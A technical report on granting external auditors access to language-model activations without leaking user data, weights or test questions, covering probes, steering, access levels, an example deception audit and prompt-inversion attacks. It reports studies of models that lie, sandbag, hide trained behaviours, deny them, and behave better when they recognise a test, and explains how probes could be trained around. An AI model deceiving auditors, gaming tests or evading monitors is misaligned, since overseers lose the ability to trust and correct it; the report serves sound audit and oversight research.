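# Giving external auditors access to model activations without leaking user data or model secrets

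## What activations are and whose secrets they hold

An AI safety audit is a structured examination of an AI system to determine what risks it poses and whether its developer's claims about it are true. In an external audit, people outside the company that built the system examine it. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots, external auditors usually type prompts and study the answers. Some questions, such as whether a model is lying, may require more evidence, so an auditor may ask for the model's activations, the numbers it computes while turning a prompt into an answer.

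Giving activations to an outside auditor is risky because software can often reconstruct a user's text from them, and they also reveal facts about the model that its developer keeps secret. The auditor needs to keep its test questions secret too, because a test loses much of its value once the developer has seen them. Anyone arranging an audit has to decide who receives which activations, on whose machines, and what happens to the activations afterwards.

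### From a prompt to an activation

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Llama 3, a family of models that Meta released for anyone to download, has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports an average of 3.94 characters per token in English. The model looks up each token in a table and replaces it with a vector, which is a list of numbers. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, each vector contains 8,192 numbers.

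The vector then goes through 80 layers. In each layer an attention block adds information from the tokens that came earlier, and a feed-forward block computes a further adjustment from the result and adds that too. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, treat the vector as a running total. For token *i* at layer *l*:

*x*(*i*, *l*) = *x*(*i*, *l* − 1) + attention(*i*, *l*) + feed-forward(*i*, *l*)

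Each *x*(*i*, *l*) is an activation, so there is one vector per token per layer. Many papers call these hidden states or representations, and call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, then turns the logits into probabilities. The software picks the next token, appends it to the text and repeats.

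Attention uses all the earlier tokens, so the activation at the 600th token depends on the 599 before it. A password in the first line of a conversation can leave a trace in every later activation.

### Weights, outputs and the cache

Training produces the weights, which are the numbers in the lookup table and in the matrices inside the layers. They stay the same for every prompt, and anyone who has them can run the model. An activation is specific to one text, and the computer normally discards it within moments.

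Outputs are the text that the model generates, sometimes with the probabilities attached. They include the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its final answer, even where the developer hides it from users. The chain of thought can differ from what the activations contain. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method for translating the activations of the company's model, Claude, into sentences. In a test of whether Claude would take destructive actions while writing code, 16% of the translations showed signs that the model had recognised that it was being tested, although its written reasoning never mentioned this. The translations are sometimes wrong, and Anthropic tries to corroborate them by other methods before relying on them.

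To generate each new token, the attention blocks need two vectors, a key and a value, for every earlier token at every layer. Software stores these in a key-value cache to avoid recomputing them. The cache is smaller than the activations it comes from. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, a key and a value together have 2,048 numbers, a quarter of an activation's 8,192. The cache can still reveal user data. In *Shadow in the Cache*, Luo, Shao and colleagues (2025) rebuilt users' inputs from it. They also point out that services keep the cache for as long as a conversation needs it, often unencrypted, whereas activations are short-lived. An audit agreement that restricts access to activations but not to the cache could therefore still expose users' inputs.

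### What auditors do with activations

A probe is a small classifier that turns an activation into a score for some property, such as deception. Most probes are linear, meaning they multiply the activation's numbers by a fixed list of numbers, called a direction, and add up the results. In *The Geometry of Lies*, Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) found one such direction by having models play deceptive and honest characters. They then subtracted the average honest activation from the average deceptive one to get the direction.

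A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites an activation as a sum of a few "features" from a large pool. Some features match ideas that people recognise, such as distress or awareness of being tested. The method processes each token separately. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) estimates that even a short transcript yields thousands to millions of feature values, many of them about syntax and other things that don't interest a safety auditor.

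Steering changes activations instead of reading them. The auditor adds a vector representing a concept while the model is running and checks whether the output changes. In *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2026) neutralised or removed explicit signs of gender in loan applicants' profiles, shifted the model's internal representation of gender, and measured the effect on its credit ratings. Across four simulated decision tasks, they found substantial dependence on protected attributes, even where ordinary tests that vary the text suggested little or no bias. Once the vector exists, the developer can run this kind of test on its own machines and return only the outputs, such as credit ratings, without releasing any activations.

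### Levels of access

The usual terms for levels of access come from software testing. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) defines black-box access as submitting inputs and seeing outputs. Grey-box access adds some internal signals, such as probabilities or a selection of activations. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights, activations, gradients (which measure how the output responds to small changes in the model's numbers) and the ability to train it further. The paper also describes "de facto white-box" access, a form of grey-box access that comes close to white-box. The auditor can run any procedure on the model through an interface but cannot copy the weights. This is an ambitious form of structured access, which means letting outsiders run defined operations on a model without handing it over.

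Writers on auditing disagree about what counts as grey-box access. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, count the raw chain of thought as black-box access, while Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, list it under grey-box. In *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), the typical grey-box investigator is a business that deploys another company's model and has the logs and prompts but nothing from inside the model. An auditor promised "grey-box access" could therefore receive no activations, so it is better for a contract to list the signals by name. Charnock and colleagues' definition is the most useful for questions of secrecy, because it counts everything the model writes as output and starts grey-box access at the numbers used to produce that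 text.

### Three parties and their secrets

The simplest secrets are what users typed, such as symptoms, passwords, or an employer's source code. The developer usually has these conversations already, but an audit adds a new reader under a contract that the users did not sign.

The developer's secrets are the weights, the code that runs them, the architecture and the training methods. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, know of no outside evaluator who has received a leading model's weights in readable form just to keep a test confidential. Much more limited access can still reveal parts of the architecture. Charnock and colleagues note that researchers can work out a model's internal width from the log-probabilities it returns. Anyone who receives a whole activation vector can find the width by counting its entries. Auditors who serve several companies may also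 unintentionally carry know-how from one to another.

The auditor's secrets are its test questions and methods. Questions sent through the developer's ordinary interface arrive in plain text. They may then slip into training data through a forgotten log, or the developer may train on them deliberately, and either way the model's next score will be too high. Accidental leaks are a realistic concern, since a 2024 study that Trask and colleagues cite found strong evidence of leaked test data in roughly half of 31 models. Methods also need protection, because a developer that knew the exact direction of a deception probe could train the model until the probe stopped responding. Cyberey and colleagues warn that vendors tend to tune a model to the tests they expect without fixing the underlying fault.

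In *How to audit an AI model owned by someone else (part 1)*, OpenMined, which writes software for analysing data its owner will not release, describes an ideal audit in which the auditor learns the answer to one approved question and nobody learns anything else. Trials have partly achieved this. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes one in which the UK's AI Safety Institute tested a model supplied by Anthropic inside an enclave, a hardware-isolated computing environment. The setup hid the institute's biology questions from Anthropic and the model's weights from the institute, although Anthropic could read the evaluation code. Both the model (GPT-2) and the questions were public stand-ins. Trask and colleagues later ran this type of test, which they call a double-blind evaluation, with a proprietary Google model and unpublished questions.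 Neither trial involved users' conversations. When the auditor writes the prompts, only the auditor's and the developer's secrets need protecting, but an audit that uses real traffic must protect users' secrets too.

How to protect activations depends on the risk the auditor poses. An honest auditor can still be hacked, which exposes whatever is on their disks. Keeping little data, deleting it early and working on monitored machines supplied by the developer all help a good deal. Deletion does nothing against a dishonest auditor, who will already have made a copy. A dishonest auditor can also design requests to extract data. Suppose the developer agrees to run any linear probe and release only the scores. Each probe gives one number per activation, so if an activation consists of 8,192 numbers, the scores from 8,192 linearly independent probes are enough to solve for all of them. Confidentiality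 agreements are a weak defence here, since OpenMined considers it almost impossible to enforce limits on what people do with information once they have it. Charnock and colleagues add that a malicious evaluator could use a version of the model without refusals to prepare a cyberattack.

Developers, too, can be careless or dishonest. A developer's promise to keep no logs may satisfy an auditor who trusts the company and worries only about deliberate copying, but it is less reassuring to one who worries about mistakes. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that prevent the developer from observing or influencing the tests.

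### An example audit

Suppose an auditor wants to know how often a deployed model lies to its users. The developer has 10,000 real conversations, each 1,000 tokens long, or about 3,900 characters of English. The model has the same dimensions as the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3, with 80 layers and activations of 8,192 numbers each, and it stores each number in two bytes. The auditor brings a deception probe like those Al Zami and colleagues tested on a model of this size. The probe takes the activations at one layer, averages them over the tokens of the model's response and computes a single score.

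One activation takes 8,192 × 2 = 16,384 bytes, or 16 KB. Across 80 layers, that is 1.3 MB per token, or 1.3 GB for a conversation of a thousand tokens. The whole set takes 13 TB. The model's 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, take 140 GB.

| What the auditor receives | Per conversation | All 10,000 conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Activations at every layer | 1.3 GB | 13 TB |
| Key-value cache | 330 MB | 3.3 TB |
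| Activations at one layer | 16 MB | 160 GB |
| One layer, averaged over the response | 16 KB | 160 MB |
| The text itself | 4 KB | 40 MB |
| One probe score | 4 bytes | 40 KB |

The full set of activations is more than 90 times the size of the weights, and even a single layer's activations, at 160 GB, are slightly larger than the weights. If a developer guards against theft by capping how much data can leave its servers, a cap high enough to let one layer's activations out in reasonable time would also let the weights out.

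Size is a poor guide to what the data reveal about users, however. The averaged activation is only 16 KB, but that is enough to hold the text of its conversation four times over. Size alone rules out recovering the conversation only in the last row of the table, because 3,900 characters of ordinary English can't fit into four bytes.

The scores are also weak evidence. Al Zami and colleagues compared six detectors, with cutoffs set so that each wrongly flagged 1% of honest answers, and none caught half of the lies on any model. If nearly all the responses in the example are honest, such a cutoff wrongly flags about 100 of them. An auditor with only the 40 KB of scores cannot tell those from the real lies. Someone would have to read the flagged conversations or look at more of the activations behind them.

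## Deciding which internal signals the audit needs

How much more the auditor in the example should see depends on what the audit must establish. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, suggest treating an audit as a statistical hypothesis test. The auditor starts from a presumption, such as that the model lies in fewer than 2% of its responses, and whoever wants to overturn it carries the burden of proof. The parties also agree on acceptable rates of wrongly failing or wrongly passing a model. Working out what evidence, and therefore what access, the auditor needs is then a statistical problem.

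An auditor can decide whether to request activations by writing down the claim being tested and asking what would look different if it were false. If the difference would show up in the model's text, the auditor has no reason to ask for activations. Even if only activations would show it, the developer may be able to run the probe or steering experiment in-house and return only the result.

### Matching questions to signals

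| Audit question | What to try with text alone | Internal signal that may add something | What the auditor needs to receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the model deceptive? | Ask the same question in a neutral setting | A probe on activations from one layer | One score per response |
| Does it know that it is in a test? | Read its reasoning; edit the reasoning and rerun | Activations at a few tokens; steering | A flag per transcript; the text after steering |
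| Does it hide capabilities? | Use versions that don't refuse; start the answer for the model | Probes; fine-tuning | Scores; answers from the retrained copy |
| Has the developer removed hazardous knowledge? | Rephrase questions on the topic | Fine-tuning on a few examples; gradient-based attacks | Answers after training or attack |

A lie differs from a mistake in that the model has the right answer but gives a different one. An auditor can sometimes establish this from text alone, if the model answers correctly when it has no reason to lie. A probe, which is a classifier trained on the model's activations, is more useful when there are 10,000 conversations to check or when the auditor wants evidence that something is absent. Casper and colleagues note that a finite number of queries can show that a failure exists but can't rule one out. Their example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to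 pander to its user's opinions. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether a user had claimed to be conservative or liberal, the model could hardly be tailoring its answers to the user's politics. That would be stronger evidence than many unbiased answers, although a badly trained classifier could also fail to find the difference.

Hidden capabilities are harder to find from text, because a model that deliberately underperforms ("sandbagging") can write the same answers as one that cannot do the task. Researchers study this with auditing games, in which one team plants a behaviour in a model and another tries to find it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that black-box access was not enough to identify the sandbagging models in a 2025 game by Taylor and colleagues. Probes may help. Fine-tuning (training the model further on new examples) may also help,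 because a little training can bring out an ability that prompting does not.

Fine-tuning is also the most direct test of whether a model has lost hazardous knowledge. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which training on a small number of harmful examples almost entirely undid a model's safety measures, so a refusal to discuss pathogens doesn't show that the model has forgotten about them. The auditor can send the training examples, have the developer train a copy, and question the copy without receiving any activations. Gradients let software search for prompts or small changes to the activations (latent-space attacks) that defeat the safeguards. The developer can run the search and return the prompts and answers without sharing the gradients.

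### Models that recognise a test

Many safety tests put a model in an invented situation and record what it does. The results mean little if the model recognises the test and behaves better because of it. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access to Maintain State of the Art* (2026), written with the auditing institute AVERI, bases its case for more access on this problem. Apollo tests unreleased models for deception. The paper uses three sets of measurements, each from a different model.

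Editing text produced the biggest change in behaviour. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo measured how often OpenAI's model o3 took covert actions, such as withholding information it should have disclosed. When the researchers removed the reasoning in which o3 speculated about being in a test, the rate rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they inserted such reasoning, it fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. This experiment did not use activations, but it requires an interface that lets the auditor rewrite the model's reasoning and have the model continue from there, which ordinary customers don't get.

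The second set of figures does come from activations. Apollo reports that Claude Mythos Preview showed unspoken test awareness in 6.5% of cases and spoken awareness in 0.8%. Both figures are from Anthropic's system card, the safety report that accompanied the model. Anthropic took the activation at the colon after the word "Assistant", where the model often stores information about its coming response, and had a second model describe it in words. In simulated audits, 83.0% of the model's turns showed no test awareness, 9.4% were ambiguous and 7.6% showed some. Apollo's two figures cover the turns where awareness appeared only in the activations or only in the text. In the remaining 0.3% it appeared in both, so awareness appeared in the text of about 1.1% of turns altogether. As a control, Anthropic checked about 2,700 turns of its own staff's coding sessions and found unspoken awareness in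 seven and spoken awareness in none.

Apollo attributes these results to both a probe and the verbal descriptions, but the system card's breakdown relies on the descriptions. Anthropic found that its probe for test awareness was noisy and only weakly correlated with the descriptions. An auditor who accepts such a probe as a substitute may therefore get a much weaker tool than the one used for the published figures.

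The third figure, 16%, comes from Claude Opus 4.6 in the test of destructive coding. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and translated their activations. They counted a transcript as test-aware if any translation mentioned a test, so sampling more tokens could have raised this share but not lowered it. The 16% is a share of transcripts, while the Mythos Preview figures are shares of turns. The researchers call their counting rule arbitrary and recommend using the results only for comparisons.

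The comparisons are fairly convincing. Anthropic reports signs of awareness on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding test, and in less than 1% of real conversations. Across 16 tests, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found rates above 5% on ten, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test. Rewriting prompts to look more realistic lowered the measured awareness or left it unchanged. The method also misses some awareness. In a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, the method detected less awareness than the model stated openly, partly because it sampled only 50 tokens from a response thousands of tokens long.

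Activations seem to reveal test awareness that text leaves out, but there is less evidence that this awareness hides bad behaviour. Anthropic steered an early version of Mythos Preview away from three related concepts, including being in a test, and used random vectors as a control. The model became somewhat more willing to cooperate with misuse, but deception barely changed, and no transcript scored above 4 out of 10 for deception. Anthropic used roughly the strongest steering that did not garble the output, so the experiment may have been unable to produce a larger effect. Because Anthropic was testing its own product, an outside auditor would want to repeat the experiment and would need a version of the model with the steering switched on.

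### Translating activations into words

The method behind the 16% figure, a natural language autoencoder, uses two modified copies of the model under study. A verbaliser *V* receives an activation *h* and writes a description of it. A reconstructor *R* receives only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training adjusts both to minimise the average of

‖*h* − *R*(*V*(*h*))‖²

which is the squared distance between the original activation and the rebuilt one. A description that omits something important leads to a poor reconstruction, so training favours informative descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' finished versions account for 60% to 80% of the variance in the activations.

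Both parts of the tool start as copies of the target model, so an outsider with activations but no weights can't build it, and the developer has to supply or host it. The verbaliser writes hundreds of tokens about every activation it reads. Running it on whole transcripts takes too much compute, so someone has to choose which tokens' activations it reads. With one target model, an autoencoder trained on a layer near the middle picked up the model's hidden motive, but autoencoders trained on activations from two-thirds of the way through the model did not. Access to activations at one layer could therefore be worthless if the developer chooses the layer. The descriptions also sometimes quote the conversation, so an auditor should handle them as user data.

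Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that these descriptions were more reliable on broad themes than on details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring tokens. However, they could only check claims about the text in the model's context. Auditors want claims about the model's reasoning, and there are no known answers to check those against.

The best evidence that these translations help an audit is an auditing game with a variant of Claude Haiku 3.5. Anthropic had trained it to exploit known flaws in a reward model, the software that scores a model's answers during training, and to conceal this. Without access to the training data, AI auditors with the autoencoder identified this motive in 12% to 15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% for those with other interpretability tools. Auditors who could search the pretraining data usually found the planted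 documents almost immediately, and the autoencoder gave them no further advantage. Access to training data can therefore replace access to activations for some questions, though developers also guard that data closely.

An activation oracle answers a specific question about an activation, such as whether the model is aware of being in a test. Such an answer suits a narrow audit better than an open-ended description and contains less text. But the oracle can also make up an answer based on the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some simple oracles and found that rewording a question could shift the oracles' scores by 10% in either direction.

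### Where black-box tools did better

Sheshadri and colleagues' results are much less favourable to internals. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, inventing citations or favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. In each model, they planted the behaviour using either transcripts that demonstrated it or documents that described it. They then trained the model to deny the behaviour, either by showing it good denials alone or by also penalising confessions. An AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned each model and made ten guesses at the behaviour. The researchers compared 13 sets of tools, running the agent 16 times per model with each set.

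With ordinary chat, the agent found the behaviour in 35.5% of runs. The best tool, in which a helper model wrote a wide variety of raw text beginnings for the audited model to continue, raised this to 58.0%. The rate was 53.2% when the helper wrote the user's side of a conversation, and 51.6% when it wrote the first words of the audited model's answer ("prefilling"). Without the helper, these three tools did no better than chat.

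The five white-box tools were two kinds of steering, sparse autoencoders, activation oracles and the logit lens, which converts a middle-layer activation directly into predicted tokens. On the easiest models, their average success rate was 46.9%, against 40.2% for chat. On the models that had learned from penalised confessions, they were 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than chat. Steering towards honesty cut the overall success rate to 22.3%, because the steered models confessed to things they had not done and the agent pursued the false leads.

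Some of these tools found the right evidence when the researchers tested them alone, but the agent failed to use it. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the tool-to-agent gap. In one case, a sparse autoencoder picked out features about competitive programming in a model that cheated on coding problems by hard-coding the expected results, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles. The gap may narrow with more capable agents, since Haiku 4.5 was a small model.

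An earlier experiment found a similar pattern. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained three families of models to use a secret (a particular word, an encoded instruction or the user's gender) while denying that they knew it. A smaller model tried to guess the secret. Making the trained model begin its answer with a phrase like "My secret is:", or having it write the user's next line, worked more than 90% of the time for the instruction and the gender, but neither method worked well for the word. The logit lens and sparse autoencoders also improved the guesses, but by less.

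Cywiński and colleagues have a good explanation for the weaker results, which is that a model can refuse a direct request for the secret without representing the secret in its activations. Activations were more informative on ordinary prompts where the model was using the secret. An auditor who requests activations therefore also needs some influence over which prompts are used. Tests with planted secrets can also be misleading. In an earlier draft of the study, the training data contained too little unrelated chat, which biased the model's activations towards the secret and made the white-box tools look unrealistically good at finding the secret word.

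Neither study rules out probes for the example audit. In AuditBench the agent had to discover an unknown behaviour, whereas the example auditor knows the behaviour and wants to measure how often it occurs. The white-box tools did not include a deception probe, and none of the 14 behaviours was acting better during tests. On the hardest models, no tool, white-box or black-box, beat chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. The clearest lesson is that auditors should ask for better black-box access before they ask for activations. Continuing raw text, prefilling answers and writing the user's turn disclose no internal numbers, but a normal chat product may not offer them.

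### Black-box access as a minimum

Cen and Alur argue that every auditor should have at least black-box access, mainly because it gives unambiguous evidence. An auditor can establish that a model produced a harmful answer without interpreting internal vectors. The same test works on any architecture and remains valid when the developer changes its training methods. It can be repeated with few resources, covers situations that have not yet arisen, and does not require the developer to disclose its technology. They accept that some audits need more, such as log-probabilities, but think full access to the development process is often unnecessary.

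Test awareness weakens the claim about unambiguous evidence, because a model's answers in a test may not show what it will do in use. Fortune (2025) reported that Apollo tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before its release and could not rule out that its low deception rates were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness". Anthropic's system card for the later Claude Mythos 5 still describes significant rates of test awareness, some of it unspoken. Apollo concludes that evaluators must assume that test awareness is always present and materially affects every black-box result.

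That claim is too broad when the test result is bad. A model that lies in a test it recognises has still lied, and because awareness tends to improve behaviour, the true rate of lying is probably at least as high as the measured rate. An auditor can reduce the doubt about clean results by using steering or activations, but also by studying real conversations, where Anthropic's measurements found almost no test awareness. The example audit uses real conversations, so it needs internal signals less than an audit built on invented scenarios does, but it has to handle users' data.

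### Parity and access levels

Apollo and AVERI propose a rule of access parity. If a developer's own evaluators relied on a kind of access, outside evaluators should get something functionally equivalent, unless the developer can show that it is unnecessary or that an alternative works as well. The rule puts the burden of proof on the developer, which knows the most about the model. It also avoids arguments about whether a method is practical, because the developer has already used it. Functionally equivalent access can still include protections. For example, a developer that steered its model internally could offer the steered version through an interface that returns only text.

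On its own, however, parity would reward a developer for never looking inside its model. Apollo therefore adds a fixed minimum of access to the raw chain of thought, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, the relevant tools and intermediate activations. This is more than many audit questions require, but it suits Apollo, which searches for deception in the most capable models and would be among those receiving the access.

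Charnock and colleagues define three levels of access, each including everything in the one before. They match these levels to the three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI.

| Level | Access to the model | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries and outputs, raw chain of thought, earlier checkpoints, versions without refusals, switches for safety filters | System prompt, topics in the training data, safeguards and their performance | At least 20 business days |
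| AL2 | Fine-tuning on the auditor's data, control over sampling, log-probabilities, filter responses | Settings used in deployment, detailed methods of internal tests | At least 20 business days |
| AL3 | Full activations, gradients and logits, fine-tuning with the auditor's own training objective, full access to filters | Detailed breakdown of the training data, full internal reports | More than 20 business days |

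In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues thought developers could clearly provide AL2 access. They knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model. Apollo's minimum includes activations, so meeting it would routinely require part of AL3.

The levels are useful for comparing audits but too coarse for granting auditors only the access they need. Activations are available only at AL3, together with gradients and everything else, and no level covers access to just a single probe score. Charnock and colleagues say developers can mix levels across model access, information and time, but the contract should still list the signals by name.

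### A request for the example audit

The auditor wants to know how often the deployed model lies to its users. The following request combines most of AL1's model access with a small part of AL3. It asks for activations only on prompts that the auditor writes. For users' conversations, it asks for scores and a supervised reading of a sample. The auditor needs the sample to estimate how many lies the probe missed, because even the best detectors miss more than half of all lies.

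1. The claim under test is that the model lies in fewer than 2% of its responses. A response counts as a lie if it contains a false statement and the model gives the correct answer when the auditor asks the same question neutrally.
2. The developer provides the version of the model that produced the 10,000 conversations, with its system prompt, and does not change it during the audit.
3. On its own prompts, the auditor can chat with the model, read the raw chain of thought, edit it and have the model continue. The auditor can also prefill answers, generate the user's turn and continue raw text.
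4. For 2,000 of these prompts, half designed to produce lies and half honest answers, the developer returns the activations at layers 30, 40, 50 and 60, averaged over each response. They take up 131 MB and contain no user data. The auditor uses them to build the probe and choose its layer.
5. If the developer suppressed test awareness in its own evaluations, it runs the same 2,000 prompts with that steering and returns the text and the probe's scores. The auditor checks whether the probe still separates lies from honest answers.
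6. The developer runs the finished probe on the 10,000 conversations and returns one score per response, 40 KB in all. Any further probe needs a new request.
7. The auditor reads every flagged conversation on the developer's systems, after the developer has removed identifying details. If nearly all responses are honest, there will be about 100. The auditor also reads 300 chosen at random from the rest. If none of the 300 contains a lie, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the unflagged responses do. The total would then be under 2% even if all 100 flagged responses were lies.
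8. Where the auditor cannot tell a lie from a mistake, the developer runs an activation oracle or verbaliser, if it has one, on tokens that the auditor selects. The auditor reads the results on the same systems and treats them as leads to check.
9. The developer lists the methods that its own staff used to test this model for deception. It offers equivalent access to each, or explains in writing why the audit does not need it.
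10. The auditor has at least 20 business days, counted from the day the interface works.
11. The auditor does not ask for weights, gradients, fine-tuning, the key-value cache or any activation vectors from users' conversations.

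## How prompts are recovered from activations

The example request keeps all activation vectors from users' conversations on the developer's machines because an auditor could turn them back into text, which researchers call inversion. An auditor with a copy of the model and the activations at every token can usually use software to recover the text word for word. An auditor without a copy of the model can train software to guess the text, and the guesses are less accurate but often readable. A single activation reveals less, but often enough to show what the user was asking about.

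### Why different prompts give different activations

It would be natural to expect activations to lose information. Attention blends many tokens into one vector, and very different texts can lead to the same next word. Yet Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that two different prompts almost surely give different activations. Let *r*(*s*, *θ*) be the last layer's activation at the final token of prompt *s*, in a model with weights *θ*. If the developer chose the starting weights at random, then with probability one

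*s* ≠ *s*′ implies *r*(*s*, *θ*) ≠ *r*(*s*′, *θ*)

both before training and after any finite number of training steps.

The proof treats the activation as a function of the weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning that near every point it equals a convergent power series. Real-analytic functions are rigid: if one is zero throughout some small region, it is zero everywhere. For two different prompts, consider the squared distance between their activations,

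*h*(*θ*) = ‖*r*(*s*, *θ*) − *r*(*s*′, *θ*)‖²

which is zero exactly when the prompts collide, that is, when they give the same activation. Unless *h* is zero for all possible weights, the weights that cause a collision form a set of measure zero. A curve drawn on a sheet of paper is such a set, since a point picked at random on the sheet has no chance of landing exactly on it.

To show that *h* is not zero everywhere, Nikolaou and colleagues need only one choice of weights that gives the two prompts different activations. If the prompts differ in their last token, the weights can switch off the layers, leaving only that token's vector and position in the activation. If the prompts differ earlier, the weights can make an attention head copy information from the first position where they differ.

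The probability that the weights land on the curve, where collisions occur, stays at zero after every training step. A step of gradient descent is also real-analytic, and it can stretch or bend a region of possible weights without flattening it to zero volume, except at a negligible set of points.

The theorem applies to models that read from left to right, with a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length. It assumes starting weights drawn at random from a continuous distribution, training step sizes between 0 and 1, and smooth functions inside the feed-forward blocks. Nikolaou and colleagues checked 18 well-known models, including Llama 3, and all used such functions. Someone could still build a model with collisions by hand, for example by giving two tokens the same vector. The proof covers gradient descent on the full data or on small batches, but developers usually train large models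 with Adam, a more elaborate method.

The theorem also treats activations as exact real numbers. If a computer stores each of the 8,192 numbers in 16 bits, one activation has 131,072 bits. Picking one token out of 128,000 takes about 17 bits, so there are more possible prompts of 7,800 tokens than possible activations, and some prompts must produce the same activation. However, nearly all prompts of that length would be gibberish, and encoding ordinary English takes far fewer bits per token.

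In practice, collisions seem to be extremely rare. Nikolaou and colleagues compared the final activations of 100,000 prompts on six models, about 5 billion pairs per model, and found no collisions. The closest pairs they inspected were pieces of code that differed only by a few blank lines at the end. In another test, they put 10,000 different Wikipedia passages before the words "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy". The next word is "dog" whatever the passage, but the activations still differed clearly. An activation can therefore keep traces of earlier text that does not affect the next word.

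### Recovering a prompt one token at a time

Knowing that different prompts produce different activations would be little help to an attacker who had to try every possible prompt. SIPIT, an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues, avoids this search by relying on the fact that each token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it. Suppose a model knows only three words, "I", "am" and "ill", and an auditor has one layer's activation for each word of the prompt "I am ill".

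1. The auditor runs the model on "I", "am" and "ill" separately, and compares the results with the first activation. Only "I" matches.
2. The auditor runs "I I", "I am" and "I ill", and compares the activations at the second word with the second one on file. Only "I am" matches.
3. The auditor runs "I am I", "I am am" and "I am ill". The third activation matches "I am ill", and the prompt is complete.

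This takes at most nine comparisons, although there are 27 possible three-word prompts. A prompt of *T* tokens from a vocabulary of *V* tokens takes at most *T* × *V* comparisons instead of *V* to the power *T*.

SIPIT usually needs far fewer tries because it uses gradients to choose the order in which it tries tokens. It starts with an arbitrary input vector and adjusts it so that the model's activation moves closer to the target. At each step, it tries the real token nearest to that vector that it has not yet ruled out, and it stops when a token's activation matches the target.

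An approximate match is enough to identify the right token. Let Δ be the smallest distance between the activations of any two candidate tokens after the same earlier text. If the error in the activation is smaller than Δ/2, the nearest candidate is always the true token, because every other candidate is more than Δ/2 away. Nikolaou and colleagues estimated these gaps for GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 12 layers, using 1,000 possible next tokens. The smallest gap averaged 1.9 at the first layer and 4.6 at the last, so the later layers tolerate more error.

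SIPIT recovered every token of 100 GPT-2 prompts, each 20 tokens long, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took more than an hour. SIPIT also recovered 50 ten-token prompts in full on versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to four bits, trying less than 0.22% of the vocabulary per token. It recovered 150 GPT-2 prompts of 100 tokens as well. The prompts made of random tokens were the quickest to recover, so a password is unlikely to be safer than an ordinary sentence.

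Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, also used gradients on GPT-2, but finished adjusting the input vector before choosing a token. With up to 2,000 candidates for each token, they recovered 66.9% of ten-token prompts exactly. With up to 10,000 candidates and twice as many adjustment steps, they recovered 97.5%. The method made most of its mistakes on common function words and recovered content words almost perfectly, so a reader could follow most of the imperfect reconstructions. In their test on 100 prompts of the same kind, SIPIT recovered every prompt and was at least 27 times faster.

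Their slower method shows how an attacker with the model's weights can tell a correct reconstruction from a plausible guess without seeing the original text. Running a correct reconstruction through the model reproduces the activations almost exactly. After a wrong token, the mismatch jumps and keeps growing, and by the end of the prompt it is about ten orders of magnitude larger than for a correct reconstruction.

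### What this means for the example audit

Suppose the developer had sent the auditor the layer 40 activations for every token of the 10,000 conversations. With 1,000 tokens per conversation and a vocabulary of 128,000, SIPIT would need at most 128 million comparisons to recover each conversation, and about 270,000 at the rate measured on Llama-3.1-8B.

The auditor would also need to run the developer's model, at least up to layer 40. This is a serious obstacle if the model is proprietary, since outside auditors do not normally receive the weights. But if the audited company is a hospital that uses Llama 3 to answer patients' questions, for example, the auditor can download the same weights. Any fine-tuning by the hospital would make recovering prompts harder.

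An auditor who can get activations for any text they submit may be able to recover prompts without having the weights. *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that needs no gradients. A language model ranks the possible next tokens by likelihood, and the attacker tries them in that order until one produces an activation close enough to the observed one. The match needs a small tolerance because different hardware rounds numbers differently. The search tried about 100 tokens per position on average.

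At that rate, recovering one of the example's conversations through an interface would take about 100,000 queries. The example request's limit of 2,000 prompts would let the auditor recover only about 20 tokens. The request also returns only averages over each response, which the auditor can't match token by token. Query limits therefore help against this attack, but only if the auditor has no other way to run the model.

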